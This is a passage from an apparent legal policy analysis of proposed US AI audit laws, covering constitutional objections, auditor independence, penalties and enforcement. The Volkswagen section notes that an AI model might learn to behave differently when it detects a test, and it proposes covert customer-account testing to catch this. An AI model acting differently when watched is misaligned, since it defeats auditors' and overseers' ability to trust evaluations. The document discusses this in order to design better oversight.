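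An appeals court held in 1981 that drug manufacturing is closely regulated, although the Supreme Court didn't include it among the four closely regulated industries it listed in *Patel*. Congress has regulated drugs since 1906, and FDA inspectors check factories against detailed manufacturing rules. Halden's auditor would mostly be checking against Halden's own safety framework and some minimum requirements that nobody has written yet. The comparison therefore supports the annual compliance audit better than an open-ended search for danger. Congress could still copy drug law's written notice, list of excluded records and criminal penalty for leaking secrets.

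### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) held that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data on its pesticides. The agency could publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' products.

The result depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted its data. Before October 1972, the law guaranteed none, so Monsanto had no claim. From then until September 1978, it guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as a trade secret, and violating that guarantee could be a taking. After that, an amended law specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto knew those terms when it chose to apply for permission to sell its pesticides, so the agency could follow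 them without owing compensation.

Notice therefore matters because it shapes what a company can reasonably expect. Confidentiality matters because a secret keeps most of its value if the auditor tells nobody. Limits on use matter because an agency could use Halden's secret methods to help Halden's competitors without publishing them.

Notice might not be enough by itself. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that selling raisins, unlike selling hazardous chemicals, is not a special benefit that the government can offer in exchange for property. It is unclear whether judges would treat a frontier model more like raisins or hazardous chemicals. In 2002 another appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the manufacturers had notice and could have stopped selling there.

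A list of training data resembles a list of ingredients, so the CLEAR Act, which would put every registered work in a public database, is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025). Under the TRAIN Act, the novelist would get only the records of her own books, in confidence, and Halden would struggle to show that those four lines of its file list were worth much to a competitor.

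xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has raised this objection in court against AB 2013, a California law that since January 2026 has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels disclosure of trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A supporter of the law objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted material that it got from other people (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)). This only partly answers xAI, because a company's selection of public material can be a secret even if each item is not. A better answer is that a high-level summary reveals little of the selection.

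The FRONTIER Act protects secrets fairly well but has some gaps. Its exemption from freedom of information requests doesn't cover the unredacted compliance reports that developers must send to the Under Secretary, so keeping those reports secret would depend on the general exemption for trade secrets. State attorneys general may also opt in to receive licensed auditors' reports, apparently in full, and the bill doesn't exempt those copies from state public records laws. If an official thinks Halden has redacted too much, the Under Secretary reviews the redaction within 30 days, but the bill gives Halden no appeal before the information becomes public.

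Even if Halden won a takings claim, it would usually get money instead of an order stopping the audit, because courts normally won't block a federal programme as a taking while the owner can sue for compensation. The risk is mainly to the federal budget, and the compensation could be large if an official published valuable information.

### Inspection and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Letting an inspector read an existing file involves much less speech than writing a report for the public, so confidential audits are easier to defend than mandatory publication. Whether a publication requirement is upheld often depends on which of three tests a judge applies. The table is based on *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

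| Test | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements required as part of commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |

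Whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on which test a court applies, since most pass the most lenient test and few pass the strictest. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) applied the lenient test to an Ohio lawyer's advertisement, which said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not say that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require lawyers to disclose those costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it refused to apply the same test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy centres post a notice about state services, including abortion, because the subject was too controversial. Judges still disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies outside misleading advertising.

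The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, has roughly distinguished between making companies disclose facts and making them state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that the state could still make them disclose their existing policies. In another case that year, it blocked a requirement for online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. Those assessments were supposed to go to the state's attorney general in confidence, so confidentiality doesn't necessarily make it constitutional to compel a company to write down its opinions.

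The court applied similar reasoning to climate reports on 9 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It let California require large companies to publish their own emissions and those from the electricity they buy. But it found that requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions was probably unconstitutional, because they would have to rely on others' data or on estimates. It reached the same conclusion about reports on climate-related financial risk, which call for predictions and value judgments on a contested subject. These rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so the state can still try to prove its case at trial.

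### xAI's challenge to California's law

The next test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, which lists twelve topics for developers' summaries of their training data (Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026)), including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they could help customers compare models. He also rejected xAI's argument that the law was really meant to root out bias, since nothing in its text requires developers to discuss bias.

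The ruling only partly favored California, as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test and thought it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility" of xAI later "prevailing on the merits." The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

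The climate ruling will probably help California. The Ninth Circuit's published decisions normally bind its later panels, and describing a company's own datasets seems closer to reporting its own emissions than to forecasting risk. According to CAIDP, two of xAI's main competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI, were already working to comply with AB 2013, which suggests the burden is manageable. But xAI could argue that deciding whether a web page is "copyrighted" requires a legal judgment about someone else's rights.

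The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable than AB 2013 on this point because it would make developers publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, which resemble the climate risk reports that the Ninth Circuit viewed unfavorably. Supporters have a good argument for requiring test scores, because Halden can report that its model answered nine of 50 questions correctly without expressing a view. They can also argue that preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than informing investors. Neither argument fully justifies requiring Halden to publish its opinion of how likely a catastrophe is.

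Halden would also have to put its auditor's findings on its website, even if it thought they were wrong. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more wary of disclosures that undercut a company's message, and an auditor's warning about a product would do that. The bill could have the Under Secretary publish the report instead.

### Private people with public power

Under the established rule, Congress may let a private body help carry out federal law only if the body is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. The dispute is over how much control the agency needs, and the recent cases involve horse racing.

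In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for racing under FTC oversight. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, first held that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the agency change them. On 11 June 2026, Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted that change but ruled unconstitutional the authority's enforcement powers, which let it investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue without the FTC's permission.

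The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but Duncan thought this was too late. He imagined a city that let private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later. Anyone, he reasoned, would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

The Sixth Circuit disagreed in December 2025, holding that the authority was subordinate because it lacked the final say over rules and enforcement (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear that case in May 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *No. 25-1325*, 2026). In August the federal government told the Court that the authority's job was to propose rules and "assist" the FTC (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, 2026). While the petition is pending, a developer based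 in Texas could bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit, where the rule is strictest.

A licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have much less power than the racing authority. It could not fine or sue Halden or stop a release, because the bill leaves those decisions to public officials. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an auditor's findings. I expect this design to survive a constitutional challenge, even in the Fifth Circuit.

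The constitutional weakness is in the rules on mandatory corrective action, which the Under Secretary would still have to write. If those rules required Halden to do whatever its auditor recommended, a private company would be setting binding requirements that no official could overrule. The auditor's choice of what to investigate could also raise a constitutional problem, since Duncan treats launching an investigation as a government function. The Under Secretary could reduce both problems by approving a general audit plan in advance and settling any dispute over access.

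### What the accounting board shows

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerns a different design, in which a single board supervises private auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Both sides in the case agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although Congress had called it a private nonprofit.

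The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President faced the same limit in removing SEC commissioners. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. It struck down the limit on removing board members but let the board continue its work.

Congress could therefore create an AI audit board, but it could not insulate the board from the President in this way. After the June 2026 ruling on the FTC, even one layer of such protection would be doubtful for a commission that enforces the law. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by relying on private firms and Commerce Department officials. Another racing case could still change the boundary between a private firm and a government office. Gulf Coast Racing has asked the Supreme Court whether the horseracing authority's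 directors need government appointments even though the authority is private, according to the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report.

### Subpoenas without a judge

The TRAIN Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would let a court clerk issue the novelist's subpoena without a judge or a lawsuit. Doing so without a judge is fairly ordinary, since clerks and lawyers routinely issue subpoenas in civil cases and a judge becomes involved only if somebody objects. Because the bill borrows the same rules, Halden could object before facing contempt, the protection that the hotels in *Patel* lacked.

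Issuing audit subpoenas without a pending lawsuit is riskier. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, and the Supreme Court said in 1988 that a court's subpoena power can't extend beyond its jurisdiction. Judge Bye raised roughly this doubt about the piracy subpoenas in 2005. Supporters can reply that the clerk is only doing paperwork, and that clerks already issue subpoenas for disputes before the Patent and Trademark Office, though those disputes are already under way. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question, and I consider the risk moderate.

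Congress could have an agency issue the subpoena and go to court if the developer refused. This would avoid the problem of whether the court has a real dispute to decide, because the Supreme Court has accepted since 1894 that a disagreement over an agency's subpoena is one. A novelist who wanted an audit would then depend on officials to pursue her request, and they might give other work priority.

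The TRAIN Act presumes that a developer who refuses to comply has copied the work, and this presumption is easier to defend constitutionally. In *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), the Court let a state treat a company's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that its defence had no merit. The TRAIN Act's presumption is milder because Halden could rebut it. However, it applies whenever a developer "fails to comply", and the bill does not specify whether a timely objection counts as a failure. Halden would have a reasonable due process complaint if a court presumed copying before a judge had ruled on its objection.

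### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use in-house proceedings to fine a man for securities fraud. Civil fines are meant to punish, and courts with juries traditionally imposed them.

The Court then explained how an agency can still start the process. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the system 8–1 on 4 June because the order was not binding. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case from scratch, to a jury if the company wants one. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the FCC can't use the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings.

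The FRONTIER Act easily passes this test because the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, must go to court to collect any penalty. A bill that let the Energy Department collect million-dollar fines without going to court would probably fail. Congress could also let each company choose between a quick agency hearing and a court, an option the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling arguably supports.

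*Jarkesy* doesn't bar an emergency order to suspend a model, because the order isn't a fine. The Court has long let governments act first and hold a hearing afterwards when public safety is at stake. In 1981 it upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous surface mining immediately, with a prompt hearing to follow. The FRONTIER Act provides a hearing within 30 days of a request, but I expect a court would prefer a faster one for a product earning millions of dollars a day.

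The bill also allows less access to court before a final order than it appears to. It preserves claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional, but does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish Halden for its chatbot's politics. Halden might have to wait up to 45 days to make that argument, though a judge would probably look for a way to hear it sooner.

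### Drafting choices that would reduce the risks

Most of these objections call for changes to the bills' procedures and would leave the main audit duties in place.

| Objection | Change to make | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search | Let a developer challenge a demand before a judge within a few days, and stop daily penalties while a good-faith challenge is pending | Some delay |
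| Taking of trade secrets | State in advance who may see each kind of record and for what purpose; punish leaks; allow an appeal before publication | Less information for the public |
| Compelled speech | Ask for test results and existing policies instead of opinions; have the agency publish the auditor's conclusions | More work for the agency |
| Private power | Let an official approve audit plans and review any finding before it has legal effect | More government staff |
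| Subpoenas without a lawsuit | Have an agency issue them and a court enforce them | Slower and less certain help for copyright owners |
| Fines without a jury | Make the government prove its case in court before it collects | Fewer and slower penalties |

Some of these changes conflict. Closer supervision of Halden's auditor by the Under Secretary would better answer the horseracing cases, but it would also make it clearer that the auditor acts for the government and must comply with the Fourth Amendment. Congress should probably accept that result, because providing a quick hearing on disputed demands is easier than defending an unsupervised auditor with real legal power.

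Emergencies need a faster procedure. If an auditor thinks a model is about to break into a water utility, a week of argument over access could be too long. Congress could let a judge order immediate access after hearing only from the government, and require a full hearing for the developer within days.

Congress should also say what happens if a court strikes down part of an audit law. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent California's emissions law back for the trial judge to decide whether the valid reporting duties could stand without the others. If they can't, companies may escape them all. Under a severability clause, judges keep the rest of a law when they remove an invalid part, but neither the FRONTIER Act nor the TRAIN Act has one. Adding a one-sentence clause could save the confidential audits if a court rejected the public reports.

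## Auditor independence, penalties and the reach of enforcement

An audit law can survive constitutional challenges and still produce worthless audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden would choose and pay its own licensed auditor, which could lose the contract if it called Halden's monitoring inadequate. Most evidence about severe risk is ambiguous, so even without a bribe, the auditor could favor Halden by interpreting that evidence generously.

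### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had made heavily polluting plants hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

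Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which for most plants was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

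The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose half of them at random and changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random sample of the auditor's readings, with a 20 percent chance of a visit.
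- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the engineers'.

At the plants that kept the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some firms audited both groups of plants at once and reported more truthfully for those in the new system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

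The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one helped, and factories in Gujarat differ greatly from AI companies. But the old system already had certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of being struck off, and it failed while the plants chose and paid their auditors. The FRONTIER Act depends heavily on a similar threat, the loss of a licence.

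### Accounting after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost it both. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* proposes that AI auditors work like accounting firms and notes that the scandal destroyed Andersen. That is a real deterrent, but fear of losing its reputation had not stopped Andersen from approving the accounts.

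Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to hire the auditor, and made the lead partner on each audit step down after five years. It also created the accounting board whose design the Supreme Court later corrected. A fee on listed companies and brokers pays for the board, so its inspectors don't depend on any one company's goodwill.

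But the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, and that Congress declined. In 2013 they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

In 2023 the board's inspectors found significant deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, and a deficiency means that the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Still, a rate that high after 20 years of inspections suggests that inspecting auditors is not enough to ensure sound audits.

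### What would work for AI

A central fund would be easy to copy, since only a handful of companies would have to pay into it. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat's plants all needed much the same measurements, while AI audits need different kinds of expertise. A team that is good at testing models for biological weapons risks may know little about computer networks. A neutral body could still choose at random from a shortlist of auditors qualified for the job.

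Surprise rechecks would work for parts of an AI audit. A second team could ask Halden's model the same 50 questions and compare the scores, or check whether staff ran a test on the day they claimed. But nobody can remeasure the adequacy of Halden's safeguards the way an engineer can remeasure smoke. Paying two auditors to agree about it would only reward them for guessing the answer most auditors would give.

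The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This power resembles Gujarat's rechecks, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to use it or a different auditor to do the work. Congress could fix both problems by requiring random rechecks by a second firm.

### Rules on independence

The bill sets stricter rules for the annual compliance auditor than for the licensed auditor, even though the licensed auditor has the harder judgment to make. In the compliance audit, Halden and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and Halden may not make payment depend on the result. But Halden could still pay in full for a harsh report and hire a different auditor the next year.

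The bill applies neither ban directly to licensed auditors. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and would lose it if a material change compromised that independence. They would also certify in each report that they had no conflicts of interest, a term the Under Secretary would define later. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent in practice, but it could only recommend changes.

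Good regulations on auditor independence would have to cover more than ownership. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, wrote for its own field. The standard overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers when it checks employment, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report for fear that the company won't invite it back.

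A legal right of access would reduce that fear, but only if Halden couldn't switch auditors. Using several auditors would also help. In September more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations and encourage those organisations to reveal where they disagree. Halden would then get a uniformly lenient verdict only if all its auditors were lenient. The letter also says that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI companies, a rule that the FRONTIER Act leaves to the Under Secretary.

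An independent auditor can still look at the wrong things. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on causes, because a licensed assessment would extend beyond the models themselves. It does badly on everyday harms, because it covers only catastrophes. To its credit, it gives developers no immunity, although Halden would surely show a jury any favourable report.

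CDT cites New York City's 2021 requirement for audits of automated hiring tools as an example of a narrow law. Employers largely decide whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders couldn't tell. In an earlier report, CDT (2025) said that assessing a system against a defined standard can be a compelling way to trigger action, while a broader investigation can show where established methods fall short. The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit roughly match these two purposes.

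The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Under this proposal, a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also favours a pooled industry fund, because small assessors depend financially on the developers they assess.

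| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant | Certification |
| Gujarat during the experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Surprise rechecks; pay for accuracy |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | The developer | The developer | No financial ties; no payment for results |
| FRONTIER Act licensed assessment | The developer | The developer | Licence; conflict rules still to be written |
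| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | Accreditation and government oversight |

Because companies would opt in to the fee, a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out unless Congress also made the audit compulsory. The clearinghouse would therefore work best as an addition to the FRONTIER Act. It would also give officials a new way to apply political pressure, because they could send the strictest auditor to a company the President disliked. Choosing auditors at random would mostly prevent that.

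### A shortage of auditors

METR used about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. If a full assessment covered ten questions of that size and took place twice a year, auditing each developer would take about 12 specialists. The top tier has roughly five companies, according to the Canary Institute's analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, so auditing the whole tier would take about 60.

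Sixty people is a small number, but the work requires rare skills and few ties to the industry. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies, and expresses hope that the Act would lead some of those experts to leave. *Ecosystem requirements*, from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, calls the supply of qualified auditors and testers the "linchpin" of good evaluation and recommends investing in training. In Britain, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists skills, quality and access to information among the market's main problems.

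Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse. Barring anyone who had worked for an AI company in the past two years would exclude many of the best candidates. Barring people only from auditing a former employer, and from taking a job with a company they had recently audited, would deal with the worst conflicts while excluding fewer candidates. The bill would also let a licensed auditor hire specialist subcontractors, as long as the auditor took responsibility for their work.

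The bill's timetable doesn't allow for a shortage of auditors. Companies would have one year to hire a licensed auditor, starting as soon as a single auditor could take a client. If that auditor could handle only one client and nobody else qualified within the year, the other companies would be breaking the law through no fault of their own. Congress could instead start the one-year period when there were enough auditors for every company.

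A shortage of auditors also makes a bad one hard to punish. Andersen's collapse left four big accounting firms. In 2005 prosecutors chose not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three. An Under Secretary with only two licensed AI auditors would have a similar reason to overlook poor work.

### Immunity for licensed auditors

Suppose an auditor approves Halden's safeguards without reading the monitoring logs, and the model then wrecks a water utility's pumps and poisons hundreds of people. Almost nobody could sue the auditor under the FRONTIER Act, because it would make licensed auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes earlier state proposals that offered legal protection to developers instead.

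The bill makes one exception, for death or serious physical injury caused by the auditor's "willful misconduct". It takes its definition of that term from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the auditor acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very serious risk. Even gross carelessness would not be enough. The victim also could not begin discovery until the auditor had had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

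The exception doesn't cover property, so if the auditor had deliberately lied and nobody was hurt, the utility could recover nothing from the auditor for the pumps, even if they cost $1 billion. The bill forbids auditors to misrepresent anything material in their reports, but its fines apply to developers. A lying auditor would lose its licence and might face prosecution under the general law against false statements to the government.

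The argument for giving auditors immunity is that none of them could pay for a catastrophe. A firm with $20 million in annual revenue would go bankrupt before it covered $1 billion in damage, and an insurer would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Without protection, competent firms might stay out of the market or hedge every finding until it was useless. NTIA's *Liability rules and standards* reports that several people who advised the agency wanted protection for researchers and perhaps some auditors.

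The argument against shielding auditors from lawsuits is that they would have less reason to be careful, especially if a client wants a quick and favourable report. NTIA also says that healthy independent evaluation may require both protections and some exposure to liability, perhaps for auditors.

Congress could avoid both ruinous liability and near-total immunity by capping an auditor's liability for gross negligence at ten times its fee and requiring insurance up to that amount. An auditor that charged Halden $5 million would then risk $50 million, which is enough to make it read the logs and perhaps little enough for an insurer to cover. Liability for deliberate lies should have no cap, and the owners of damaged property should be able to sue over them.

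### Volkswagen's test mode

Honest auditors can still be fooled. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, and every model had passed the official tests.

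Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by accident in 2013, when they drove a few cars around California with portable emissions equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of much larger sums for repairing or buying back cars.

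Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in emissions tests as on the road, so checking that the two matched would not have exposed the cheating. Similarly, a file hash, or even a perfect proof that Halden's customers were getting the audited model, would not show whether the model behaved differently when it detected a test. A model might learn to do this in training without anyone at Halden intending it.

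Testing cars in ordinary use was the remedy that worked. Halden's auditor could use customer accounts to send tasks that look like real work, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of what it did for real customers. Halden should not know in advance which accounts belong to the auditor, for the same reason that the engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced.

### A million dollars a day

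The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, or about $274 million a day. The table compares the maximum penalties with revenue, assuming one violation.

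| | Revenue per day | $1 million daily penalty | $10 million penalty for breaking an emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company at the bottom of the middle tier | About $46,000 | 22 times daily revenue | 219 times daily revenue |
| A company at the bottom of the top tier | About $4.6 million | 22% | 219% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | About $274 million | 0.4% | 3.7% |

A flat penalty therefore threatens the smallest companies most, although the largest ones probably have the most dangerous models. Suppose Halden has grown to $50 billion in annual revenue and could earn an extra $20 million a day by releasing a model that it should hold back under its own safety framework. If the government had a one in four chance of proving this, a fine of $1 million a day would amount to an expected penalty of $250,000 a day. The fine would have to be $80 million a day to cancel the gain. A fine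 set as a percentage of revenue would scale better. The European maximum of 3 percent would cost Halden $1.5 billion, as much as about four years of fines at $1 million a day.

Several violations at once would raise the total. If Halden refused its auditor access, missed the deadline for its follow-up report and failed to publish a summary, it could owe $3 million a day. The bill doesn't specify whether withholding 200 documents is one violation or 200, so the penalty could be $1 million or $200 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* read similar wording in the June draft as capping a continuing violation at $1 million a day.

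Court orders would probably worry Halden more than fines. The Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction, and executives who defied it would risk jail for contempt. The bill also requires Halden to follow its own framework, so a judge could arguably order it to withdraw a model released in breach of that framework.

Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order would face up to ten years in prison. An order against Halden's model would also cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary of Commerce decided otherwise. Halden couldn't avoid the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* calls for serious criminal penalties for any material non-compliance, but the FRONTIER Act creates them only for breaking emergency orders.

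The Volkswagen case suggests another sanction: refusing to approve a company's next product. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model, but the fine for failing to register would be only $10,000 a day, and registration wouldn't depend on an audit. Congress could require a current audit for registration. This would be very effective, but it would also create the licensing system opponents fear.

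### When the records are missing

Suppose Halden tells its auditor that the model answered nine of the 50 weapons questions correctly, but Halden has deleted the transcripts. The auditor can repeat the test on the current model, but can't confirm how the model answered before the release. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late.

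The bill would make top-tier developers and their auditors keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but it doesn't clearly require Halden to create detailed test logs. The section on fines also omits the duty to keep records from its list of violations, along with the duty to show officials the unredacted report. This looks like a mistake in the paragraph letters cited, because the list includes a paragraph about state attorneys general that a developer could hardly violate. A judge could still order Halden to keep its records, but the order wouldn't restore any it had already deleted.

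Companies in trouble sometimes destroy evidence. Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, though the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 over faulty jury instructions. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction, among other charges. But intent is hard to prove. In federal lawsuits, a judge generally must find that a party meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic files before telling a jury to assume the files were damaging to that party. Halden could blame a routine policy of deleting logs after 30 days.

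The simplest solution is to treat any test Halden can't document as one it didn't run. Halden would then have violated its framework, and the daily penalty would apply. The TRAIN Act's presumption of copying works similarly.

### Who could investigate and sue

The federal Attorney General could sue under the FRONTIER Act, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive developers' reports. The water utility and the novelist could not sue under the Act, but the utility could still bring an ordinary negligence case against Halden, because the bill preserves state laws that apply to everybody.

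State attorneys general are a useful backup if the President's appointees won't act, but the federal government could block their cases. Once the U.S. Attorney General sued over a violation, no state could start its own case about it, and a judge would have to pause any case a state had already begun. The state could revive its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A friendly U.S. Attorney General could therefore sue Halden and quickly settle for a token sum, which might end both cases.

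Enforcement also requires someone to uncover violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for creating an office to receive incident reports without giving it power to investigate them. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the Under Secretary could demand the unredacted assessment and supporting materials for companies in the top tier. For other companies, the office would depend mostly on what developers chose to tell it. The paper favors the aviation model, in which one body collects confidential reports and another, with subpoena power, investigates crashes.

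Such a body also needs its own statute. In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order had created, published a respected investigation of a Microsoft breach. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo while it was investigating another attack.

### State audit laws

Illinois has gone further than any other state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for access, record-keeping and publication, according to the Transparency Coalition. The act doesn't create a licensing system for auditors. In early 2027, after the state commission's study, Virginia legislators may consider a bill to create one.

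The Transparency Coalition counts California among the states that have enacted audit measures, but the Institute for Law & AI says that California's SB 813 failed. The Coalition describes SB 813 as setting up working groups on standards for auditors, and a companion measure, AB 1405, as creating a state register and banning unregistered AI auditors. Neither measure, as the Coalition describes it, would require a developer to hire an auditor.

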